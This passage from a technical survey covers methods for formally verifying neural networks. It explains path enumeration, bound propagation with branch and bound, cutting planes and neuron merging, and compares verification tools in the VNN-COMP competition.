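ResNet18 and VGG16 are standard image classifiers, far larger than DeepCheck's network. The comparison favours PyCT a little, because its times leave out the calculation of influence. Some images were already misclassified, so a changed label is not always a new error. The result is unknown for the 200 cases in which PyCT found nothing. Hong and colleagues state that their method is not a verifier and may miss counterexamples.

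### Enumerating every feasible path

To prove a property by symbolic execution, a tool has to cover every path that a permitted input can take. In *Neural Network Verification with DSE*, Böing, Howar and colleagues tried this in 2022 with dynamic symbolic execution, which drops a path as soon as its conditions contradict each other. They first list all the feasible paths of a network and then check the property on each one. The checks are easy to run in parallel, and the list can be reused for any number of properties.

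Checking feasibility after each layer can be much faster than building every path first, because if the first layer's phases are contradictory, one query removes every path that begins with them. For a network with 19 ReLUs, checking after each layer took five hours, or 50 minutes on a server with 72 processors. Building all 524,288 paths before checking any had not finished after five days.

They compared the method with general SMT solvers on a network with 38 ReLUs:

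| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| List all feasible paths, in parallel | 15 h |
| Check one property on these paths, in parallel | 5 min 25 s |
| Check the property in one formula, MathSAT | 43 min |
| Check the property in one formula, Z3 | 5.9 days |

For a single property, MathSAT is much faster. The list saves about 38 minutes on each property, so recovering the 15 hours would take 24 properties of similar difficulty. Katz and colleagues had only ten properties for ACAS Xu, and most applied to just one of the 45 networks.

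Unlike DeepCheck or PyCT, this method can prove a property for all permitted inputs, and it is complete if the solver is complete. But Böing and colleagues call their results preliminary, and 38 ReLUs is far fewer than the 300 that Reluplex had handled five years earlier.

### Does an early branch rule out later ones?

In software, pruning works well because nearly all pointer assignments are invalid. For plain binary trees with seven nodes, only about one in 16 million is valid. Böing and colleagues report that about 1% of phase combinations were feasible in their tests. They don't give a count for each network, and the figure is very unlikely to hold for the larger one, because 1% of 2³⁸ is 2.7 billion paths, too many for an SMT solver to check in five and a half minutes, even on 72 processors. DeepCheck follows one path per image, so its experiments don't show how many paths are feasible.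 Hong and colleagues measure path length but not the share of paths that are feasible.

The clearest contradictions come from neurons with opposite weights. Böing and colleagues give the example of two neurons that share a single input, with weights w and −w, and can never both be positive. A small network in *Towards Rigorous Understanding of Neural Networks via Semantics-preserving Transformations* (2023) has such a pair, with weighted sums x1 − x2 and x2 − x1. One such pair removes a quarter of all paths. However, there is no particular reason to expect training to produce exact opposites. The first layer of DeepCheck's network has ten neurons and 784 inputs. Unless the neurons' weight vectors are linearly dependent, all 1,024 combinations of phases would be possible if the pixels could take any value, so only the limits on pixel values can rule any out.

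Later layers offer more chances for the phases of earlier ReLUs to settle the phase of a later one, but these depend on the exact weights. In the network with three ReLUs, the phases of h1 and h2 settled the phase of g in three cases out of four. Subtracting 0.5 from the weighted sum of g reduces this to two, because g can then be inactive even when h1 is active and h2 is not.

Two other ways of reducing the search in the heap case do not work for networks. Lazy initialisation leaves a pointer unspecified if the program never reads it, but a network computes every neuron on every run. Korat skips trees that differ only in the names of their nodes, but two neurons with different weights are not interchangeable.

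Finding a contradiction also takes more computation. repOk can detect a loop after reading two fields, but a conflict between phases may involve many inequalities, each containing all the inputs. The tool therefore needs a solver to find it, as BLISS did for the rule about black nodes.

Restricting the inputs to images close to one original helps more, because many neurons then stay in one phase and need no branch. Upper and lower limits on a neuron's weighted sum are enough to establish this.

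## Image classifiers: abstraction with branch and bound

For an image whose pixels may each change by at most ε, a verifier computes a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the weighted sum entering each ReLU. If l is at least 0, the ReLU is always active, and if u is at most 0, it is always inactive. Researchers call the other ReLUs unstable, and most of the effort in verifying image classifiers goes into them.

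The property itself compares scores. If the original image has label k, the verifier must prove that

f_k(x) − f_i(x) > 0

for every other class i and every permitted image x. With ten classes, that makes nine differences. Luna, a tool that LeCates and Wu released in 2026, adds such differences to the network as one more linear layer. The verifier then needs a lower limit for each of them, and a positive limit proves that the label cannot change to class i.

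### Why splitting the inputs fails

A colour photograph from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 has 32 × 32 pixels with three values each, or 3,072 inputs. Halving every input range is infeasible even for the 784 pixels of a digit image, and halving only a few does very little to narrow the neurons' ranges. If a neuron sums 784 pixels with weights of equal size, halving the range of one pixel narrows the range of the sum by one part in 1,568, compared with one part in ten for the five inputs of an ACAS Xu network.

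Verifiers therefore split on ReLUs when the input is an image. Each split can double the number of cases, so verifiers also need bounds tight enough to settle most cases early.

### Intervals and the triangle

The simplest limits are intervals. If the pixels of an image c can each move by ε, a first-layer neuron with weights w and constant b has a weighted sum in the range

w · c + b ± ε · (|w₁| + … + |wₙ|).

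This range is exact, but it can be wide. With 784 weights of average size 0.05 and an ε of 0.1, the sum can move by 3.92 in either direction. In later layers, intervals also don't capture how neurons depend on each other, as in the two-neuron network, where the interval for y = h1 − h2 was [−1, 1].

A more precise method records how each ReLU's output depends on its weighted sum z. Consider an unstable ReLU, with z in [l, u] and l < 0 < u. Its graph runs along the axis from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then rises to (u, u). The graph is convex, so the straight line between its two end points never lies below it. That line has slope u/(u − l) and passes through (l, 0), which gives

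ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

The lower limits are ReLU(z) ≥ 0 and ReLU(z) ≥ z. Together with the upper limit, they enclose a triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), which researchers call the triangle relaxation. It replaces the "or" between the two phases with conditions that a linear-programming solver can handle, but it also allows points inside the triangle that are not true ReLU outputs. The upper limit is furthest from the true output at z = 0, where it equals −ul/(u − l). This is 0.5 for l = −1 and u = 1, and 0.09 for l = −0.1 and u = 1. Accurate limits in early layers therefore make the triangles in later layers smaller.

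In the two-neuron network, both weighted sums equal x and lie in [−1, 1]. The triangle gives h1 ≤ (x + 1)/2, h2 ≥ 0 and h2 ≥ x, so

y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − max(0, x).

The right-hand side is largest at x = 0, where it equals 0.5. The triangle relaxation therefore proves y ≤ 0.75, which intervals could not, but it does not prove y ≤ 0.25.

### One line above and one below

Linear-programming solvers are slow on large networks. Faster methods keep the upper line of the triangle but use a single lower line, α · z, where α can be any number from 0 to 1.

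A zonotope bounds each unstable ReLU between two parallel lines. Each neuron is a weighted sum of the inputs plus error terms with fixed ranges. In the two-neuron network, h1 = x/2 + e1 and h2 = x/2 + e2, where e1 and e2 lie between 0 and 0.5. The x/2 terms cancel in the difference y = h1 − h2, leaving e1 − e2, which lies in [−0.5, 0.5]. PyRAT and CORA use zonotopes. NNV and nnenum use star sets, which add linear inequalities to a similar description. Star sets can represent a ReLU network's outputs exactly if the tool splits every unstable ReLU.

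DeepPoly and CROWN, two names for the same analysis, let the lower line have a different slope from the upper one. To find an upper limit for an output, the tool starts with the formula for that output and works back through the layers:

1. Replace each neuron that has a positive coefficient with its upper line.
2. Replace each neuron that has a negative coefficient with its lower line.
3. Insert the weighted sums of the previous layer and repeat until only inputs remain.
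4. Find the largest value over the permitted inputs, using the same formula as for a first-layer neuron.

For a lower limit, the tool swaps the two kinds of line. In *ConstraintFlow*, Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2024) wrote all of DeepPoly using 13 lines of code in a language designed for such analyses. They identify this backward substitution as the step of DeepPoly that takes the most computation.

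For the two-neuron network, the substitution gives y ≤ (x + 1)/2 − αx. The maximum of this bound over x in [−1, 1] is 0.5 + |0.5 − α|. The 13-line version of DeepPoly always sets α to 0, which gives y ≤ 1, no tighter than the interval bound. α-CROWN adjusts α and finds the best value, α = 0.5, which gives y ≤ 0.5.

| Method | Lower limit used for h2 | Resulting limit on y |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0 | 1 |
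| Zonotope | x/2 | 0.5 |
| DeepPoly with α = 0 | 0 | 1 |
| α-CROWN | αx, with α adjusted to 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Full triangle | 0 and x together | 0.5 |
| True maximum | | 0 |

Linear bounds usually give better results than zonotopes because their slope can be chosen, but here a poor choice loses that advantage. In a real network, every unstable ReLU has its own slope α, and the tool improves them all by gradient steps, as in training. Any α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the tool can stop after a few steps and remain sound.

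Luna is a new C++ implementation of α-CROWN. It first computes intervals, then runs the slower backward passes only for neurons that the intervals leave unstable. LeCates and Wu compared it with auto_LiRPA, the library behind α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, on 200 CIFAR-100 instances with networks of 2.5 to 3.8 million weights. On a GPU, Luna took 13 seconds on average and auto_LiRPA took 25, with equally tight bounds. On CPUs, Luna finished 170 instances within five minutes each and auto_LiRPA finished 100. Neither tool accounts for rounding errors in its bounds.

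### The limit of relaxing one neuron at a time

By 2019, researchers had published many variants of these methods, and each seemed to improve a little on the last. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) showed that most of them approximated the same linear program, which uses the full triangle for every ReLU, and that none of those could give better limits than the program's exact solution.

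They then computed the exact solution to see how good it was. This meant solving two linear programs for every hidden neuron, to find its lower and upper bounds, and then one for each wrong label. The experiments took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines.

The table shows some of their results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The robust error is the share of test images that the network misclassifies either as they are or after some permitted change. Attacks give a lower bound on this error, and proofs give an upper bound. The exact solver ran for up to an hour on each problem.

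| Training | ε | Ordinary error | Robust error, at least | At most, exact solver | At most, full triangle | At most, fast method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.02 | 2.05% | 10.16% | 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Normal | 0.03 | 2.05% | 20.43% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 3.33% | 16.25% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| For verifiability | 0.1 | 4.09% | 14.45% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

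For the network trained on attacked images, the fast method left 55% of the test images undecided. The full triangle left about 45%, so years of computation reduced the undecided share by less than a fifth. In a second experiment, Salman and colleagues looked for the largest ε at which they could prove an image robust. On MNIST, for networks trained normally or on attacked images, the smallest ε at which attacks succeeded was 1.5 to 5 times as large as the largest provable one. They concluded that better relaxations of single neurons would not close the gap. The second experiment used only ten images from each dataset, but the first used the MNIST test set, and its results support the same conclusion.

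In the two-neuron network, the triangles lose precision because each one constrains a single neuron. At x = 0, they allow h1 = 0.5 and h2 = 0, even though the two neurons are always equal. An inequality that involves both neurons, such as h1 ≤ h2, excludes this point.

An extra inequality of this kind is called a cutting plane. It holds for every actual input but cuts off part of the relaxed region. In the conflict-learning example, neurons A and B are never active together. The verifier can give each neuron a variable that is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is inactive, and require that the two variables add up to at most 1. GCP-CROWN builds cutting planes into bound propagation and can take them from a mixed-integer solver. BICCOS derives them from conflicts found during the search, much as NeuralSAT learns clauses.

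*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez et al., 2025) measured the effect of cutting planes on CIFAR-10 networks with an ε of 2/255. On one network, β-CROWN proved 42% of the images robust without cuts, 47.5% with cuts from a mixed-integer solver, and 48% with BICCOS. No verifier could exceed 53% on this network. The average time per proved image rose from 4 seconds without cuts to 10.5 seconds with the solver's cuts and 9 seconds with BICCOS.

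*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) still treats one neuron at a time, but relaxes the ReLU together with the inputs to its weighted sum rather than with the sum alone. Its fast algorithm gave better results than solving the triangle relaxation exactly. The method would not help in the two-neuron network, because each ReLU there has only one input and the triangle is already as tight as possible.

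### Branch and bound

Branch and bound removes the error of a triangle relaxation by splitting on the relaxed ReLU, which is linear in each of the two resulting cases. If the bounds for a case prove the property, the verifier drops that case. Otherwise, it splits on another unstable ReLU. Once it has split on all of them, every remaining case is a linear problem that it can solve exactly. Branch and bound is therefore complete, apart from rounding errors, even though each bound may be inconclusive.

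In the two-neuron network, one split on whether h1 is active is enough to prove y ≤ 0.25. If h1 is active, then h1 = x and h2 ≥ x, so y ≤ 0. If h1 is inactive, then h1 = 0 and h2 ≥ 0, so y ≤ 0. The split therefore also proves the stronger property y ≤ 0, which halving the input range could not prove.

How much a split improves the limit depends on which ReLU is split. A split on h2 would leave the upper limit at 0.5 unless the verifier also recalculated the limits of h1. Computing the result of splitting every unstable ReLU would take too long in a large network. A common rule, BaBSR, estimates how much each split would improve the limit and picks the one with the highest estimate. Another, filtered smart branching, takes the best few candidates from BaBSR and computes the limit each would give before choosing.

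### How β-CROWN uses the splits

Each split adds a condition. If a ReLU is active, its weighted sum must be at least 0. A linear-programming solver can add this inequality to its constraints, but ordinary bound propagation cannot enforce it, so the smallest output it finds may come from an input that the split has excluded.

Suppose the verifier wants to prove y ≥ −0.25 for the two-neuron network and has split on h1. In the active case, h1 = x and x ≥ 0. The upper line for h2 gives

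y ≥ x − (x + 1)/2 = (x − 1)/2.

For x in [−1, 1], the smallest value of the right-hand side is −1, at x = −1. But x = −1 does not belong to this case. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solve this by subtracting a multiple of the condition:

y ≥ (x − 1)/2 − βx, with β ≥ 0.

This is valid because βx is never negative when x ≥ 0. For β = 0.5, the x terms cancel and the limit becomes −0.5. Like the slopes α, the multipliers β can take any permitted value and the result stays sound, and the tool adjusts both by gradient steps. A network with 50 splits has 50 multipliers. If the tool keeps the limits of the hidden neurons fixed, the best values of α and β give the same result as the linear program with the split conditions.

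The multipliers also let the verifier detect cases that contain no input. Suppose the search makes neurons A and B, with weighted sums x − 0.6 and 0.4 − x, both active. The verifier can then subtract β(x − 0.6) and β(0.4 − x) from the lower limit. These terms sum to −0.2β, so the limit rises by 0.2β. Increasing β raises the limit without bound, and once the limit is positive, the verifier can drop the case. Without this step, bound propagation could miss the contradiction even after splitting on every ReLU, and the search would not be complete.

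All these calculations are matrix multiplications of the same form for every case, so a graphics processor can handle many cases at once. A linear-programming solver gains little from such hardware because each of its many steps depends on the one before. On a common set of CIFAR-10 problems, Wang and colleagues report that branch and bound was up to 1,000 times as fast with β-CROWN as with a linear-programming solver. If the search is stopped early, it still gives a valid lower limit, which is the smallest of the lower limits for the open cases and those already proved.

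α,β-CROWN combines these parts. It computes limits for all neurons with α-CROWN, then splits on ReLUs and uses β-CROWN to bound the resulting cases in batches, with cutting planes from GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. For small networks, it can instead pass the limits to a mixed-integer solver. Another component, GenBaB, extends the splits to functions other than ReLU.

### Clip-and-Verify: using the splits in every layer

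The limit of −0.5 in the last example is still too weak to prove y ≥ −0.25, because the upper line for h2 was calculated for all x in [−1, 1]. When x ≥ 0, h2 is always active, so y is exactly 0. The verifier would get this result if it recalculated the limits of h2 after the split.

For large networks, recalculating all limits after each split takes too long. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, recalculation took ten seconds per case for a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons. Earlier tools therefore computed the hidden neurons' limits once at the start and improved only the final limit during the search. Clip-and-Verify, part of α,β-CROWN since 2025, offers two ways to update the hidden neurons' limits with less computation.

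The first, relaxed clipping, shrinks the input ranges. Bound propagation turns each split condition into a linear inequality on the inputs, a · x + c ≤ 0. For each input, the tool sets all the others to the values that make the inequality easiest to satisfy, which leaves a limit on that input. If x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1 and a split requires x1 + x2 ≤ 0.5, neither can exceed 0.5, so the permitted square shrinks to a quarter of its area. The tool then inserts the new ranges into the linear bounds it has already stored for each neuron. In the example with three hidden layers, this took 0.3 seconds instead of ten.

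The smaller square still contains points such as (0.5, 0.5) that violate the condition. Complete clipping avoids this by applying the inequality directly to each neuron's limit, again with a multiplier β. For a single inequality, the limit as a function of β consists of straight pieces, and the best β is at one of the bends, so the tool can find it by sorting the bends, without gradient steps. With several inequalities, it adjusts one multiplier at a time. This took 0.0028 seconds per round on a graphics processor. The commercial solver Gurobi took 2.47 seconds for limits of similar accuracy, even when Zhou and colleagues allowed it only ten iterations.

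Relaxed clipping probably achieves little on images, because thousands of other pixels can usually compensate for any one pixel. The next table gives the share of images proved robust on benchmarks where Zhou and colleagues used complete clipping on selected neurons. The upper limit is the highest share any verifier could reach.

| Dataset and network | β-CROWN | With BICCOS cuts | With cuts and clipping | Upper limit |
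|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv, ε = 0.3 | 71.0% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 76.5% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Adv, ε = 2/255 | 45.5% | 48.5% | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv, ε = 2/255 | 47.0% | 51.0% | 51.5% | 65.0% |
| CIFAR-100, VNN-COMP 2024 | 59.5% | 60.5% | 65.5% | 84.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet, VNN-COMP 2024 | 67.5% | 69.0% | 72.0% | 78.5% |

Clipping raised the share of images verified by up to five percentage points on the larger benchmarks, but not on two of the smaller networks, where cutting planes had already closed most of the gap. For CNN-B-Adv, 13.5% of the images remain undecided at an ε of less than one hundredth of the brightness range. On a small vision transformer, clipping without cuts raised the share verified from 59% to 61% and halved the average time.

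The savings were larger on benchmarks with few inputs, where the tool splits input ranges. On ACAS Xu, complete clipping reduced the number of cases from 7.2 million to 1.5 million and the total time from 281 to 169 seconds. On a benchmark of neural controllers, it removed 96% of the cases, but the time fell only from 115 to 84 seconds because each case took longer. On nn4sys, a benchmark of networks used inside computer systems, complete clipping halved the number of cases but increased the time from 1,581 to 2,846 seconds. Relaxed clipping removed fewer cases there but cut the time to 1,194 seconds.

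### Merging neurons into a smaller network

All the methods so far keep the network and simplify the sets of values its neurons can take. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* instead simplifies the network by merging neurons. The property must have the form y ≤ c for a single output y, and the smaller network must never give a lower output than the original.

Suppose x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1, and

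h1 = ReLU(3 · x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(2 · x1 + 2 · x2), y = h1 + h2.

To merge h1 and h2, take the larger weight for each input and add the outgoing weights:

h = ReLU(3 · x1 + 2 · x2), y′ = 2 · h.

The inputs are never negative, so h is at least as large as h1 and h2, and y′ is at least as large as y. The maximum of y′ is 10, which proves y ≤ 10 with one neuron instead of two. This bound is too loose to prove y ≤ 9, and the verifier might return x1 = x2 = 1, where y′ = 10, as a counterexample. The original network gives y = 8 on this input, so the counterexample is spurious and the tool has to restore the two neurons.

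Taking the larger weights works only if a higher value of the neuron increases the output. Before merging, the tool therefore splits each hidden neuron into up to four copies, so that each copy has outgoing weights of one sign and affects the output in one direction. Within each layer, it then merges only copies that match in both sign and direction. Splitting can expand an ACAS Xu network from 300 ReLUs to 1,200. Merging as far as possible then leaves at most four neurons in each of the six hidden layers, or 24 in all. The tool usually stops earlier, because such a small network would produce many spurious counterexamples.

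Each spurious counterexample guides the next refinement, as in the software tools that Kroening and colleagues describe. *Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (2022) builds on the same scheme of four types. A weakness of the loop is that the solver starts over after every refinement. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022) addresses this weakness by storing facts the solver derived about the smaller network as lemmas that remain valid for the refined one.

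The original experiments used ACAS Xu networks. In most cases, Marabou was significantly faster with merging than without it, and a small abstract network was usually enough to decide the property. These results are limited evidence that merging helps with image classifiers, which are much larger.

CORA includes a newer form of merging that uses the permitted inputs. It computes an interval for each neuron, removes groups of neurons with similar intervals, and adds their possible contribution to the next layer as a range. For example, if a neuron's output lies between 0.9 and 1.0 and its outgoing weight is 2, CORA can replace its contribution with the range from 1.8 to 2.0. A ReLU that is inactive for all permitted inputs can be removed without loss of precision. With a small ε, many neurons have narrow intervals, so this form of merging seems better suited to local robustness than a form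 that must hold for all inputs.

Merging could also make proofs easier to check. The size of Marabou's proofs depends on the number of splits, which can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose a two-part proof that the smaller network satisfies the property and that it covers the original network. They expect shorter proofs but describe the work as preliminary and have not yet evaluated it.

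### Training networks that are easier to verify

The last row of Salman and colleagues' results, for the network trained for verifiability, differs greatly from the others. The exact solver decided every image within its time limit, and the fast method came within four percentage points of the exact answer. During training, the network's developers used a fast relaxation to compute an upper limit on the loss, the measure of error that training reduces, over all permitted changes to each image. They adjusted the weights to lower that limit, rather than minimising only the error on the original images. The network thus learned weights for which the relaxation is accurate.

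At ε = 0.1, this reduced ordinary accuracy slightly, to 95.9%, from 96.7% for the network trained on attacked images and 98% for the one trained normally. The fast method could prove 81.7% of the test images robust, compared with 28.7% for the network trained on attacked images. For larger changes, the loss of ordinary accuracy was severe. Each row below is a separate network, trained and tested with the same ε:

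| ε | Ordinary accuracy | Verified accuracy, exact solver | Verified accuracy, fast method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95.9% | 85.6% | 81.7% |
| 0.2 | 84.3% | 63.7% | 58.3% |
| 0.3 | 60.8% | 40.2% | 33.2% |
| 0.4 | 32.0% | 16.8% | 12.1% |

Verified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust. These networks date from 2019 and have only 200 hidden neurons, so the table shows the trade-off but not what current training methods can achieve.

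The relaxation used in training does not have to be precise. Salman and colleagues cite Sven Gowal and others, who trained networks with plain intervals and, after careful tuning, reached the best verified accuracy of the time. Intervals are usually far too loose for a normally trained network, but training can produce weights for which they are accurate enough. Kai Xiao and others instead trained networks so that more of their ReLUs stay in one phase, which speeds up an exact solver but makes the network less accurate.

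Better verifiers have reduced the need for such training, at least on simple images. The MNIST network CNN-A-Adv, trained on attacked images, has a verified accuracy of 76% at ε = 0.3, just below its upper limit of 76.5%. The small network trained for verifiability reached 40.2% at the same ε, although the two networks differ in both architecture and training. Training on attacked images can still produce networks that the best current methods cannot fully verify. The CIFAR-10 network CNN-B-Adv, for example, has a gap of 13.5 percentage points between its verified accuracy and its upper limit.

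## VNN-COMP: tools compared on common benchmarks

VNN-COMP runs every tool on the same problems, whereas developers who test their own tool choose the networks, the time limit and the competing tools. The latest edition took place in Lisbon in July 2026. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 teams entered 13 tools and that α,β-CROWN won. According to Zhou and colleagues, that tool had also won every year from 2021 to 2025.

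### Rules and scores

An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. In 2025 the organisers used 16 benchmarks in the regular track and 9 in an extended track. In 2026 they used 24 regular benchmarks with 3,373 instances and 6 extended ones with 245. The organisers run all the tools themselves on rented Amazon machines. Each team chooses between machine types that cost about the same, such as one with 64 virtual processors or one with 32 and a graphics processor.

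A tool gets 10 points for a correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, and loses 150 for a wrong one. An answer of "unknown" or a timeout scores 0. Guessing therefore raises a tool's expected score only if its guesses are right more than 15 times out of 16. Speed does not affect the score as long as the tool finishes within the time limit.

The organisers then divide each tool's points on a benchmark by the best tool's points and multiply by 100. On ACAS Xu in 2026, for example, nnenum solved 183 of 186 instances and gave one wrong answer. It got 1,830 − 150 = 1,680 points and the best tools got 1,860, so its score was 90.3. Negative totals count as 0. Every benchmark has the same weight, so the 12 instances of cersyve (safety certificates for controllers) count as much as the 1,080 of safeNLP (text classifiers).

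The table gives regular-track results for both years. The organisers calculated the 2025 scores both with and without a numerical tolerance; the table shows those without.

| Tool | Main method | Score 2026 (max. 2,400) | Solved 2026 | Score 2025 (max. 1,600) | Solved 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | bound propagation with branch and bound | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1,566.9 | 2,575 |
| Vibecheck | bound propagation, zonotopes, star sets, branch and bound | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | – | – |
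| PyRAT | zonotopes with splits on inputs or ReLUs | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 1,228.4 | 2,092 |
| NeuralSAT | conflict learning with bound propagation | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 1,430.2 | 2,437 |
| NNV | simulation, then star sets | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 796.4 | 1,101 |
| CORA | zonotopes with splits on inputs and neurons | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 987.2 | 1,872 |
| Bright | bound propagation with branch and bound | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | – | – |
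| n2v | star sets and zonotopes | 984.5 | 1,677 | – | – |
| SuperSimple | attack, then bound propagation without splits | 665.3 | 1,551 | – | – |
| ACT | abstraction with branch and bound | 650.3 | 1,558 | – | – |
| nnenum | star sets with ReLU splits | 489.3 | 1,378 | 740.3 | 1,596 |
| SobolBox | sampling and optimisation | 450.8 | 559 | 593.3 | 1,439 |
| Agate | attack, and intervals with input splits | 0 | 254 | – | – |

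Vibecheck, a new tool, came second. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, a programming assistant based on a language model. The organisers detected no wrong answers from it.

Six of the nine people who wrote the 2026 competition report also belong to a team that entered a tool, though none of them is on α,β-CROWN's team. The organisers publish the result files and scoring scripts, so outsiders can recalculate the scores.

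The extended track tests expressiveness more than the regular track does. Four of its six benchmarks exist only in VNN-LIB 2.0, the version of the property language that can refer to several networks or several runs of one network. One of these four concerns monotonicity in ACAS Xu networks. All 50 of its properties were false, and four tools found a counterexample to every one. α,β-CROWN had or shared the highest score on all six benchmarks, but only six of the 13 tools appear in the track's ranking.

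### The same methods in most tools

Kaulen and colleagues observed in 2025 that the best tools seemed to converge on linear bound propagation with branch and bound, run on graphics processors. The 2026 results confirmed this. Tools that began in different families now share many of their parts, so the ranking compares particular combinations of methods. NeuralSAT combines conflict learning with abstraction. nnenum, which is built around star sets, now also has bounds similar to those of DeepPoly and CROWN and can use the commercial solver Gurobi.

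SuperSimple, which does no splitting, gives some idea of how much splitting contributes. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University wrote it as a simple baseline. It first looks for a counterexample by following the network's gradient, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and returns "unknown" if neither proves the property. In 2026 it found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, or 27% as many. A standard attack can thus find most of the counterexamples in the competition, but most of the proofs need more than one pass of bound propagation.

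The comparison exaggerates the effect of splitting, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and has no results on eight of the benchmarks. The results also depend on which instances a benchmark includes. On CIFAR-100, SuperSimple proved no properties and α,β-CROWN proved 127, but the benchmark's creators had removed every image that plain CROWN could verify. On malbeware, a set of malware classifiers whose instances were not filtered this way, SuperSimple solved 149 of 150. Kaulen suggests that such easy benchmarks no longer help measure progress among the best tools.

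### Different strengths

The ranking below the top two places changes from one benchmark to the next. The table shows how many instances each of five tools solved in 2026. A dash means the tool either did not enter or solved nothing.

| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT | nnenum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 | 62 |
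| SAT ReLU | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 | 100 | 31 |
| nn4sys, computer systems | 194 | 194 | 184 | 163 | 121 | 22 |
| safeNLP, text classifiers | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,047 | 963 | 841 |
| CIFAR-100, photographs | 200 | 160 | 158 | 119 | 137 | – |
| Relusplitter, rewritten networks | 120 | 120 | 120 | 94 | 108 | – |
| Stability of a drone controller | 80 | 80 | 80 | 8 | – | – |
| Traffic signs, binary networks | 45 | 36 | 22 | 1 | – | – |

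PyRAT solved more instances than NeuralSAT on nn4sys and safeNLP, and fewer on SAT ReLU, CIFAR-100 and Relusplitter. A user deciding which to use would need to know what kind of network to expect, or run both.

These figures show little need to run another tool alongside α,β-CROWN. It solved at least as many instances as any other tool on every regular benchmark but two. On Tiny ImageNet, Vibecheck solved one more, and on a benchmark of small vision transformers, ACT returned "proved" for all 200 instances while α,β-CROWN proved 123. Tools with equal totals may still have solved different instances. α,β-CROWN also combines several methods and can use cutting planes on one benchmark and a mixed-integer solver on another, so its lead does not rule out real differences in strengths between those methods.

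The total score also rewards breadth, because a tool gets 0 for a benchmark it cannot read. Bright supports only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks and entered 11 benchmarks. It scored 1,000 in total on those 11, slightly more than PyRAT's 995. PyRAT came third and Bright seventh because PyRAT also scored on the other 13.

### Limits of the competition

None of the 13 tools is a software model checker such as CBMC or ESBMC, so the results can't be used to compare bounded model checking with constraint solving and abstraction. The competition also leaves out most questions about controllers that act on their surroundings repeatedly. *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS*, by Sasaki et al., describes a separate competition for these closed-loop systems.

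Participants vote on which benchmarks count. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of them vote for it, and the extended track if it gets at least one vote. Teams therefore have a reason to prefer benchmarks that their own tools can handle. Teams also propose benchmarks. In 2026, seven of the 24 regular ones came from the developers of α,β-CROWN, which placed first or second on all seven. But proposing a benchmark doesn't guarantee a high rank on it. CORA placed eighth on its own team's benchmark, and NeuralSAT placed third on Relusplitter, which its team had proposed.

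Time limits are short, because the limits of all instances in a benchmark should add up to at most six hours. The average limit was 141 seconds in the regular track and 20 seconds for safeNLP. Someone certifying an aircraft component could let a verifier run for days, as Katz and colleagues did with Reluplex, and the tools might rank differently with that much time.

More time does not always settle the question, as a benchmark by Kaulen shows. He took six image classifiers trained for verifiability and ran α,β-CROWN for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 60,000 robustness properties. It timed out on 2,994 of them. For CIFAR-10 with an ε of 2/255, two of the networks gave these results:

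| Network | Ordinary accuracy | Verified accuracy | Timeouts | Verified accuracy if every timeout were robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-7 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% | 72.6% |
| Wide CNN-7 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% | 74.6% |

The wider network has lower verified accuracy, but it could be the more robust of the two, because the verifier left more of its images undecided. For the competition, Kaulen selected 60 properties of varying difficulty, 18 of which had timed out in his own test. With an average time limit of six minutes, α,β-CROWN solved 38, Vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16.

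Developers may also adjust their tools to each benchmark. NNV's team says it does this, while NeuralSAT's developers say their tool runs without tuning. Most of the benchmarks have been in use for several years, which makes tuning easier. The results show what a tool can do when its developers configure it for a known kind of problem, and a new user with a new network may get much worse results. Ladner and colleagues suggest less tuning in future editions.

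### Rerunning a counterexample

When one tool claims that a property holds and another claims that it fails, the organisers require the second tool to supply an input as a counterexample. They run the network on that input, and if the output violates the property, the first tool was wrong.

Rounding complicates this check. In 2025 the organisers found that the same input could produce slightly different outputs on different hardware, so that a violation on the developer's machine disappeared on theirs. They calculated the results twice, once without tolerance and once accepting counterexamples that missed a violation by up to one millionth.

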